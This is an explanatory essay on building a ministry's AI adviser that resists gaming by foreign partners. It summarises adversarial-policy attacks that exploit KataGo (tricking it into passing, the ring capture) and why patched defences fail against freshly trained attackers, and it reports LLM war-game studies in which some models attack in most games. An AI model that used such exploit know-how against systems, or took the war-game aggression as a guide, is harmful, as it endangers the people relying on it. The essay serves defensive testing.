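Suppose the simulated partner finds three tricks. An empty summit costs 1 and brings access worth 3. Suspending disputes in the last week of the quarter costs 2 and brings 4. Building a port without equipment costs 8 and brings 9. The developers respond by dropping summits from the score and counting disputes on random days, so the first two tricks no longer bring access. A fresh opponent then finds it can relabel its disputes as "technical consultations", which costs 3 and brings access worth 5. The table shows exploitability at four budgets.

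| Budget | Original adviser | Revised adviser, old tricks only | Revised adviser, fresh opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Exploitability never falls as a partner's budget grows, because a richer partner can leave money unspent. It is most worrying when exploitability rises at low budgets, since even a poor partner can then afford the tricks. Developers who only replayed the old tricks would conclude that a partner needs a budget of at least 8 to game the revised adviser, but the fresh opponent does it with a budget of 3.

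The partner's gain can be a poor measure of the harm to the ministry. The partner gains only 1 from the empty port, but the ministry gives away access worth 9 and may plan its naval deployments around a port it can't use. Stockpiling real shells, by contrast, may benefit both sides.

### Adversarial policies in Go

The board game Go provides a well-documented example of this kind of test. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These opponents used adversarial policies, which are strategies that make a particular player perform badly. They had access to the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not to the network's parameters.

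One opponent learned to trick the Go program KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. Training the opponent took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

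The repair looked complete until the researchers trained a new opponent against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The new opponent got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits" (a measure of how much KataGo searches before each move), a setting at which KataGo was much stronger than the best humans. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of a typical game that it went on to lose. The opponent lost to human amateurs, so it was exploiting a specific weakness, not playing better Go.

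KataGo's official training then began to include ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, much like the procedure above. The other used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the weakness.

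| Defence | Against known attacks | Against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Won all 1,000 games | Lost 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions in training | Lost no games to the original ring attack | Lost 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | Lost 81% at 512 visits to one opponent, 42% at 65,536 to another |
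| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Similarly, *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that an attacker's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 version fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536. Developers should therefore test an adviser with the same amount of computation it will have in use, because a weakness may matter less when the system can compute for longer.

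Most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring trick, which human players find easy to counter. But an opponent restarted from an early stage of training learned a quite different attack, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. Developers should therefore retrain their old opponents and also train some new ones nearly from scratch.

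Tseng and colleagues found that defending a program against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. Building that collection would take most of the computing. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

Go's rules are fixed, so the researchers didn't have to guess what an opponent could do. Their attackers could also play unlimited practice games, whereas a real partner sees one decision a quarter unless it obtains a copy of the adviser. The Go results are good evidence that a repaired system can have further weaknesses, but they don't show how quickly a foreign government would find them.

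Other fields show the same cycle. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, observes that defences tend to be designed for specific attacks and typically don't resist other kinds. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents revised attacks and defences over eight generations for a driving robot and a walking humanoid. New attacks beat old defences, some failures persisted, and the attackers eventually began to target the new defences themselves. Each robot had only one run, so the pattern may not be typical. As a control in the humanoid test, the researchers also ran each attack with no defence in place and excluded those that had no effect, so that a defence got no credit for stopping a harmless attack.

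### Language models as simulated partners

A computer can score millions of Go games, so developers can train an opponent that starts with little prior knowledge. A ministry would more likely use a language model to play the partner, since the model's training data already includes some material on summits, trade and diplomacy.

In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) compared three OpenAI models with the standard theory of strategic classification, in which people put their effort where it raises their score most. They simulated 1,000 people for each of five kinds of decision. The models received a description of the task but not the scoring rule, and chose how much effort each person should put into each feature, such as education or debt. The table gives the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

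| Decision | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for people who follow a language model's advice. That seems fair for most of the decisions, but the loan results show that a tester who relies on language models to find gaming can miss the most effective strategy. The theoretical applicant put most of its effort into taking out more real-estate loans, which raised its score while barely improving its true qualification for credit. The models gave sensible financial advice, such as reducing debt, and achieved at most about a tenth of the possible rise in score.

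The models might have found it if they had seen the rule. A simulated counterparty should have the rule and be able to try plans and see the results. Developers should also run an ordinary optimisation program on the same rule, because the program will pick the most profitable act even if no sensible adviser would suggest it.

Models also differ in how aggressive they are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which each player chose in each period to attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking an opponent who did nothing, and worst by doing nothing when the opponent attacked. Any attack ended the game.

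War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic two-player games. The rate rose to 81 per cent with three players and fell to 42.5 per cent when two players could exchange public messages. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. Overall, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet's. Sonnet had no wars in the basic game but went to war in all 20 games with a known end.

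A ministry that tested its adviser only against Sonnet in an open-ended game might conclude that partners are trustworthy. It should use several models, vary whether they know when the relationship will end, and plan for the most damaging result. A deadline also made GPT-5.2 more aggressive in Payne's crisis simulations. Chupilkin cautions against applying the results directly to states. A real government could be more cooperative or more dangerous than any of these models.

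Governments may also be less calculating than an optimiser. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) used formulas instead of language models to simulate applicants with three biases from psychology. The applicants cared more about losses than about equal gains, judged their chances against a rough reference point, and overestimated small probabilities.

A rule designed for perfectly rational applicants can then fail in two ways. In the treaty-renewal example, the pass mark of 7 allowed for two units of padding. If nobody pads, the ministry refuses every partner with a true score between 5 and 7, which is two fifths of the deserving partners if scores are evenly spread from 0 to 10. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. If partners are so afraid of losing the treaty that they add three units, those with true scores between 4 and 5 also pass, which is under-defence.

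Across six datasets, a rule designed for rational applicants was 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate when applicants had the biases. Against those applicants, a rule that allowed for the biases was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the rule designed for rational ones. But these applicants had the kinds of bias that the improved rule assumed. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong assumption about behaviour can reduce a rule's accuracy, but it does not show that real applicants or governments behave this way.

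### Gaps in the simulation

A simulated partner can choose only from acts that the developers thought of, at the costs they set. Nobody can list everything a government might do the way a Go program lists legal moves. In the worked example, the empty port cost 8. If a rival power offered to build it for nothing, the partner would gain 9 from the trick without spending any of its budget, and the test would have missed it.

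A passed test shows only that the opponent used in it failed to find an exploit, so measured exploitability is a minimum and a better search may find more. The Go program KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did.

A small test can be unreliable even as a measure of performance against the opponent tested. After KataGo trained on ring positions, one version won all 50 games against the original ring attacker at a low search setting. That result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 6 per cent. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same version, even though KataGo was searching much more than in the earlier test.

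Developers can partly check a simulation by seeing whether it reproduces past gaming. They would give the simulated counterparty the rule and costs that applied at the time, withhold what happened, and compare its choices with the historical record. A simulated auditor in Gujarat should report many pollution readings just inside the legal limit, as real auditors did. The amount of gaming should also match, but the model in the Kenyan phone experiment greatly overestimated it. Developers could correct for this by scaling down the simulated response, then test the correction on cases they hadn't used to set it.

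Lv and colleagues estimate the strength of each bias from paired observations of agents before and after they manipulated their features. A ministry could get roughly similar pairs by collecting both self-reported and independent scores for the same quarters, as it would when switching to independent measurement.

Past cases are an imperfect guide, though. A language model may repeat the results of the Gujarat experiment from its training data instead of working out what an auditor would do. Past cases also include only gaming that somebody discovered, so a simulation that matches them closely may reproduce only the clumsier cheating.

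### Finding gaming after deployment

Once the ministry uses the adviser, real partners may find tricks that no simulation included. The ministry can't identify the partners who use them by looking for high scores, because some partners will have earned theirs. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) study this problem in US health insurance, where the government pays insurers more for patients with more diagnoses. Reporting unjustified diagnoses is illegal, but it still costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

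In their model, an insurer whose patients truly have a condition at rate d* reports the rate d that maximises

R(d) − λc(d − d*).

Here R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game. If R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, the insurer exaggerates by 1/(2λ). Suppose insurer A has a true illness rate of 5 per cent and λ = 10, while insurer B has sicker patients, with a true rate of 12 per cent, and λ = 30. A then reports 10 per cent and B reports about 14 per cent. A exaggerates three times as much as B, even though B reports more illness.

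Without knowing the true rates, the government can't calculate λ. The 10 per cent that A reported might be entirely accurate or invented. Chang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the government can still rank the insurers by their willingness to game if it estimates what each would have reported for the same patients. B would have reported about 7 per cent for A's patients, so A is more willing to game than B.

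They tested several ways of making this estimate on artificial data with 20 agents, where they knew which five were the worst offenders. When the agents' circumstances differed widely, auditing the seven agents ranked highest by the best method caught 4.3 of the five on average. A standard method that looks for unusual records caught 2.6. Ranking by reported rates alone could do worse than choosing at random. When the agents' circumstances were alike, the best method lost its advantage over the standard one.

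The evidence from real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues used records for 37,893 patients to rank US states by how readily providers seemed to diagnose diabetes, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health system. States that ranked higher for gaming tended to have more for-profit providers. This fits the suspicion that profit encourages exaggeration, but the largest of these correlations was only 0.29. With 104 comparisons, about five would appear statistically significant by chance, and the researchers had no audit results to check the ranking against.

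A ministry could use the same approach to compare the munitions stocks that partners report, given their army sizes, budgets and recent purchases. But the method assumes that the data include every relevant difference and that gaming explains any remaining gap. Thirty states probably differ in too many ways for those assumptions to hold. A ranking puts some state at the top even if none is gaming, so the ministry should use it to decide where to send inspectors, not whom to punish. Chang and colleagues recommend trying such a system alongside existing audits before anyone acts on its results.

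The ministry can also watch how partners respond when it changes an incentive. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a partner pads its score by mβγ. With m at 1, raising the weight β from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the score of a partner whose gaming ability γ is 1, and 0.4 if γ is 4. If a partner's true conduct hasn't changed in the meantime, it doesn't affect the difference between the two scores. The ministry could raise the weight for a random half of its partners, so that a war or recession affecting everyone isn't mistaken for a response to the new weight. A partner that really improved would show the same increase, however, so inspectors would still have to check what caused it.

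Inspectors should still choose some partners at random, as with the invoice checks. When they find a new trick, the developers can add it to the simulation at its real cost and repeat the search with a fresh opponent.

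## How much slower does each defence make the adviser, and how can they be combined?

Responsiveness is how soon and how strongly the adviser's advice changes when a partner's real conduct changes. Every defence against gaming reduces it. Inspectors take time to find an empty depot, and an adviser that gives little weight to a proxy reacts weakly even when the proxy is accurate. Statisticians have worked out how soon anyone can detect a change in noisy data, and the ministry can use their results to measure the delay.

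### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose the partner delivers fuel to a shared base, and the ministry records the amount every week. Deliveries fluctuate even when the partner's conduct is steady. A ministry that raises an alarm after one bad week will raise many false ones, while one that waits for overwhelming evidence will notice a real change late. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, analysed this trade-off. The shortest average delay that any detector can guarantee is roughly

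ln(A)/D,

where A is the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed, and D is the information in each observation. D is larger the more the figures after the change differ from those before it. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains, each new observation supplies D units of evidence on average, and the observer needs ln(A) units to keep false alarms that rare.

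If deliveries follow a normal distribution and their average drops by d standard deviations, D is d²/2. If A is 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, a drop of one standard deviation takes about 6.9/0.5 = 14 weeks to detect, and a drop of half a standard deviation takes about 6.9/0.125 = 55 weeks. Any delay in reporting the figures adds to these times.

Lorden showed that a simple method called CUSUM achieves this limit as A becomes very large, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024). To look for a drop of one standard deviation, the ministry works out how many standard deviations each week's delivery is below normal, subtracts a half, and adds the result to a running total. If the total becomes negative, the ministry resets it to zero. While the partner behaves, the total tends to fall by half a point a week and keeps returning to zero. After the drop, it tends to rise by half a point a week,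 and the ministry raises the alarm when the total passes about 5.

That takes about 10 weeks, because the formula somewhat overestimates the delay when A is only 1,000. The smaller drop takes about 31 weeks. But the ministry won't know in advance how big the drop will be, and *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) points out that a detector designed without that knowledge will generally do worse. For example, a CUSUM designed for a drop of a full standard deviation needs about 39 weeks to detect a drop half that size. The ministry would therefore be sensible to plan for 14 and 55 weeks.

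Accepting ten times as many false alarms would save less than five of the 14 weeks. But if an opportunist pads its deliveries so that only half of a one-standard-deviation drop is visible, the delay rises from 14 weeks to 55. If it hides the whole drop, the figures look the same as before, D is zero, and an alarm will come only by chance. A weekly proxy that the partner can game may therefore be slower than an annual check that it can't game. The formula assumes that the change doesn't depend on the alarm setting. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that delays can be far longer when it does.

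### Comparing the five defences

The table compares the defences in the ministry's case. The delays follow from the assumptions in the examples, so they are not field measurements.

| Defence | Typical delay | What is lost while waiting | Who bears the cost | Remaining way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly signals | Five months of joint patrols | Cooperation with reliable partners that have yet to qualify | Mainly honest partners, which pay for the signal | Outspend honest partners when the prize is worth more to a cheat |
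| Down-weighted proxies | 14 to 55 weeks, plus reporting time | Part of the response, since access changes by less than conduct does | Honest partners that improve, and the ministry when a partner gets worse | Pad the score more skilfully than other partners |
| Inspections | 15 months to find one empty depot | The missing shells | The ministry pays the inspectors, and the partner gives up some secrecy | Cheat at places or on promises that inspectors don't check |
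| Independent measurement | Weeks for customs records, sometimes years for surveys | Advice based on current figures | Mainly the ministry | Stage what the instrument records |
| Lagged outcomes | Five years | The chance to correct 20 quarterly recommendations | Honest partners that wait, and the ministry | Behave until the scoring date, then defect |

The inspection figure is based on quarterly visits to two of the ten depots. Each visit has a 20 per cent chance of finding the empty one, so inspectors need five visits on average. Monthly visits would cut the delay to five months but cost three times as much.

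Down-weighting doesn't delay the evidence. If the ministry sets the weight at 0.59 to discourage padding, it learns about a fall in the score as soon as it would with a weight of 1, but the cut it makes to access is only 59 per cent as large.

### Honest partners that cannot afford to signal

Costly signals can exclude honest partners that are poor, and waiting doesn't fix this. In the patrol example, a month of patrols cost a reliable partner 1 and an opportunist 2, and five months of patrols earned a concession worth 10. If a reliable partner has only two seaworthy ships and each month costs it 3, it would have to spend 15 to get 10, so it doesn't take part. If the ministry lowered the requirement to three months, the poor partner could take part at a cost of 9, but every opportunist could do so at a cost of 6. No threshold admits the poor partner and keeps opportunists out, because each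 month costs the poor partner more than it costs an opportunist.

The adviser should at least avoid treating a partner's silence as proof of bad faith. Suppose 50 of 100 partners are reliable and the other 50 are opportunists, but 15 of the reliable ones are too poor to patrol. If those 15 and all the opportunists stay at home, a silent partner has a 23 per cent chance of being reliable. The ministry can look for evidence that costs poor partners less, for example by paying for inspections itself.

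It can also hold back part of the concession instead of asking for a deposit. The partner then needs no money at the start, but a poor government may find the wait hardest. If that government discounts future payments by 30 per cent a year, a payment of 10 in four years is worth 2.4 today, compared with 6.6 at the 10 per cent assumed earlier.

### Crises that end before the evidence arrives

freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026) uses the Correlates of War dataset to calculate how long wars between states have lasted since Napoleon. The median is 139 days, or about 20 weeks. If a partner's support fell by one standard deviation on the first day of such a war, and its figures reached the ministry six weeks late, the alarm would come as the war ended. A half-standard-deviation fall would take more than a year to detect.

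Some wars leave more time. A few lasted for years, which raises the mean to 408 days. Crises may also last longer for an alliance than for a state acting alone. *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration* analysed 255 crises since the Second World War and estimates that coalitions lengthen them by about 284 days. But a long crisis can still require a decision in its first week. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, count a situation as a crisis partly because decision-makers know they have limited time to respond.

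Most of the evidence about an ally's reliability therefore has to exist before the crisis starts. The ministry can still watch the ally during the crisis but shouldn't expect its routine indicators to give a timely warning.

### Matching the concession to the evidence

The ministry doesn't need the same evidence for every decision. Let p be the probability that the partner is reliable, B the ministry's gain from a concession if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. The concession is worth making if

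p ≥ L/(B + L).

For a concession that the ministry can withdraw, L depends on how quickly the ministry notices a problem. Suppose it gains 10 from granting tariff preferences to a reliable partner and loses 0.1 a week from granting them to an opportunist. If detection takes 14 weeks, reporting six and changing the tariff four, the loss is 2.4, and the ministry needs only a 19 per cent chance that the partner is reliable. Even the silent partners in the patrol example meet that threshold. If detection takes 55 weeks, the loss is 6.5 and the threshold rises to 39 per cent.

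Missile technology is different because the ministry can't take back what the partner's engineers have learned. If the possible gain is again 10 but the loss is 40, the ministry needs to be at least 80 per cent sure.

The size and reversibility of a concession should therefore match the quality of the evidence for it. Signs that take little time or effort can support small steps the ministry can undo, while larger steps need verified evidence or a long record. Developers should be careful about which steps they call reversible. If importers in the ministry's own country come to depend on the partner's goods, ending the preferences will hurt those importers too, and L should include that harm.

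### Two partners over five years

A combined objective could apply this rule in three stages. In the table, each partner starts with a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, and the percentages allow for gaming by partners that know the rules. The ministry gains 10 from the loan if the partner is reliable and loses 20 if not, so the loan is worth making only if the partner is at least 67 per cent likely to be reliable.

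| When | Evidence | Reliable partners that pass | Opportunists that pass | Probability of reliability after passing | Concession | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Prompt answers, meetings and votes | 90% | 70% | 56% | Tariff preferences | 19% |
| End of year 1 | Inspections and customs records | 90% | 40% | 74% | Loan | 67% |
| Year 5 | Loyalty when a rival offers a better deal | 95% | 25% | 92% | Missile technology | 80% |

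A reliable partner and an opportunist that both pass the first two stages look identical to the ministry, and both get the tariff preferences and the loan. In year four a rival power offers each of them a better deal. The reliable partner refuses and receives the missile technology a year later. The opportunist accepts, stops repaying the loan and cuts its cooperation. The ministry notices and withdraws its preferences after 24 weeks.

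The opportunist has cost the ministry 22.4: 20 on the loan and 2.4 on the preferences. If the ministry had granted everything at the start, it would have lost 62.4. The stages reduce the loss, but they also exclude some honest partners. If mistakes at the three stages are unrelated, 77 per cent of reliable partners and 7 per cent of opportunists pass all three.

The adviser's own score can be provisional too. When it recommends a loan, developers can score the recommendation at the loan's expected value on current evidence, pB − (1 − p)L. At the end of year one this is 2.3 for both partners. By year five the reliable partner's loan is worth 7.5 and the opportunist's has lost 20, so the developers revise the first score up by 5.2 and the second down by 22.3. They then retrain the adviser on the corrected records, but until then it will keep treating both recommendations as equally good.

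If the probabilities are accurate, upward and downward revisions should balance out over many partners. After a run of downward revisions, the ministry should demand more evidence before making new loans, without waiting for every five-year result.

Machine-learning researchers have tested this idea in less adversarial settings. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) uses early signs to help an algorithm learn about outcomes that arrive late. Under the paper's assumptions, the delay adds to the algorithm's regret instead of multiplying it. In tests on data from GitHub and an online marketplace, the method learned faster than the baseline when the early signs were useful and did about as well when they weren't. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) also combines imperfect early signs with the delayed reward. Neither paper shows that its method would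 work against a partner that fakes the early signs.

### Provisional rewards in banking

Banks have used provisional rewards for years. A banker can earn a large bonus on a deal that fails long afterwards. Regulators tried to prevent this after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Deferral delays part of the bonus, malus reduces the deferred part before the banker receives it, and clawback makes the banker repay money already received.

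The delay has to be long enough for harm to come to light. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) set a minimum deferral period of four years for important risk-takers at British banks, down from seven for some senior managers. The regulator's analysis found that 70 per cent of harmful outcomes were discovered within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. The true shares may be lower, since the analysis can't include problems that nobody has discovered.

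The timing of the payments also matters. Under the new rules, a bank must defer 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 per cent of the rest, which comes to £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. If it pays this in four equal annual instalments, only £117,000 is left after three years, when more than half of the harmful outcomes have yet to emerge. A ministry that copied this schedule would have little left to withhold by then, so it should keep more of the concession for the final payment.

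Clawback is hard to use. The Financial Stability Board's *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (2024) reports limited evidence that firms use it, largely because of legal costs and the risk to their reputations. Labour laws can prevent it, and court cases have taken years. Malus is easier to use because the bank still has the money. The ministry should likewise rely on withholding concessions, since it would struggle to recover a loan from a hostile government and couldn't recover technology at all. The adviser's developers don't face this problem when they revise its score.

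Even malus requires someone willing to apply it. Silicon Valley Bank's pay committee knew about weaknesses in the bank's risk management but didn't cut bonuses because it feared executives would leave. The bank failed in 2023. A ministry might hesitate to penalise an ally whose ports it needs for the same reason.

The threat of losing pay can also lead people to game a different measure. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared 236 non-financial American firms that adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts with 236 similar firms that didn't. Managers at the adopting firms did less to make profits look better through accounting judgements, but more through real decisions such as cutting research. Total manipulation did not fall. Where such decisions increased, profits and share returns improved, but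 the gains had disappeared after three years.

This pattern is close to the ministry's original problem, in which a partner that can't safely falsify its records turns to real but empty acts, though the match isn't perfect because firms chose whether to adopt clawback. A two-period model in *Clawbacks and Earnings Management* likewise bases early pay on a figure that managers can manipulate and later pay on cash flows that they can't. Stronger clawback can cause the same substitution, and can cause manipulation where weak clawback would cause none. The ministry should therefore revise scores whenever the five-year outcome is poor, not only when it catches a partner lying.

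Competition between partners may weaken the threat. In a laboratory experiment with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus reduced risk-taking when participants' bonuses depended on their own results, but much less when bonuses depended on results relative to other participants'. A ministry that promised its loan to the highest scorer among thirty partners might have the same problem, so it would do better to set a fixed standard.

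An outsider can also pay for the penalty. A bank that recruits a trader from a rival often replaces the deferred pay the trader leaves behind. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights explains that this can protect the trader from clawback for earlier wrongdoing, so British regulators require the replacement pay to carry the same conditions. The ministry has no such regulator, so if it is holding back a concession worth 10, a rival power can offer the opportunist 11 to defect.

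A partner might also demand a larger concession in return for waiting. In a similar case, research on six large British banks, described in Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?*, found some evidence that deferral raised total pay.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) argue in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that shareholders who want their bankers to take risks will respond to compulsory deferral by changing other parts of the bankers' pay. In their model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only if the bankers have good job offers elsewhere, and very long deferral always backfires. This is less of a concern for a ministry that chooses to defer its concessions. But if a parliament imposed long delays on a ministry eager for a deal, the ministry might promise partners larger concessions to compensate.

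### When a large decision can't wait

Matching concessions to evidence is hardest when the ministry must make a large, irreversible decision at once. Suppose a war is about to start, and a partner in its second year asks for the missile technology. The ministry puts the partner's reliability at 74 per cent, below the 80 per cent it normally requires, and the five-year evidence won't exist for at least three more years.

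Refusing to help a reliable partner is also harmful. If the ministry would lose 50 from the partner's defeat, helping it is worth 60 instead of 10, and the required probability falls from 80 to 40 per cent. The ministry should then agree. But an opportunist can exploit this by exaggerating the threat or provoking a crisis when it wants something. The ministry should check the emergency separately from the partner's loyalty. Satellite images of an army massing at the border may be available within a day, and the partner can't easily fake them on its own.

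The ministry may also be able to make the decision easier to reverse. It could send missile batteries with its own crews and bring them home afterwards, without handing over the designs. If that reduced the possible loss from 40 to 10 while still preventing defeat, a 14 per cent chance that the partner was reliable would be enough to justify sending them.

Some requests, such as one for the designs, can't be granted in a way that can be undone. The adviser can then only report its 74 per cent estimate, the age of the evidence behind it and the harm each mistake would do. If the ministry stopped inspecting the partner years ago to save money, it can't make up for the missing inspections in the week before a war.
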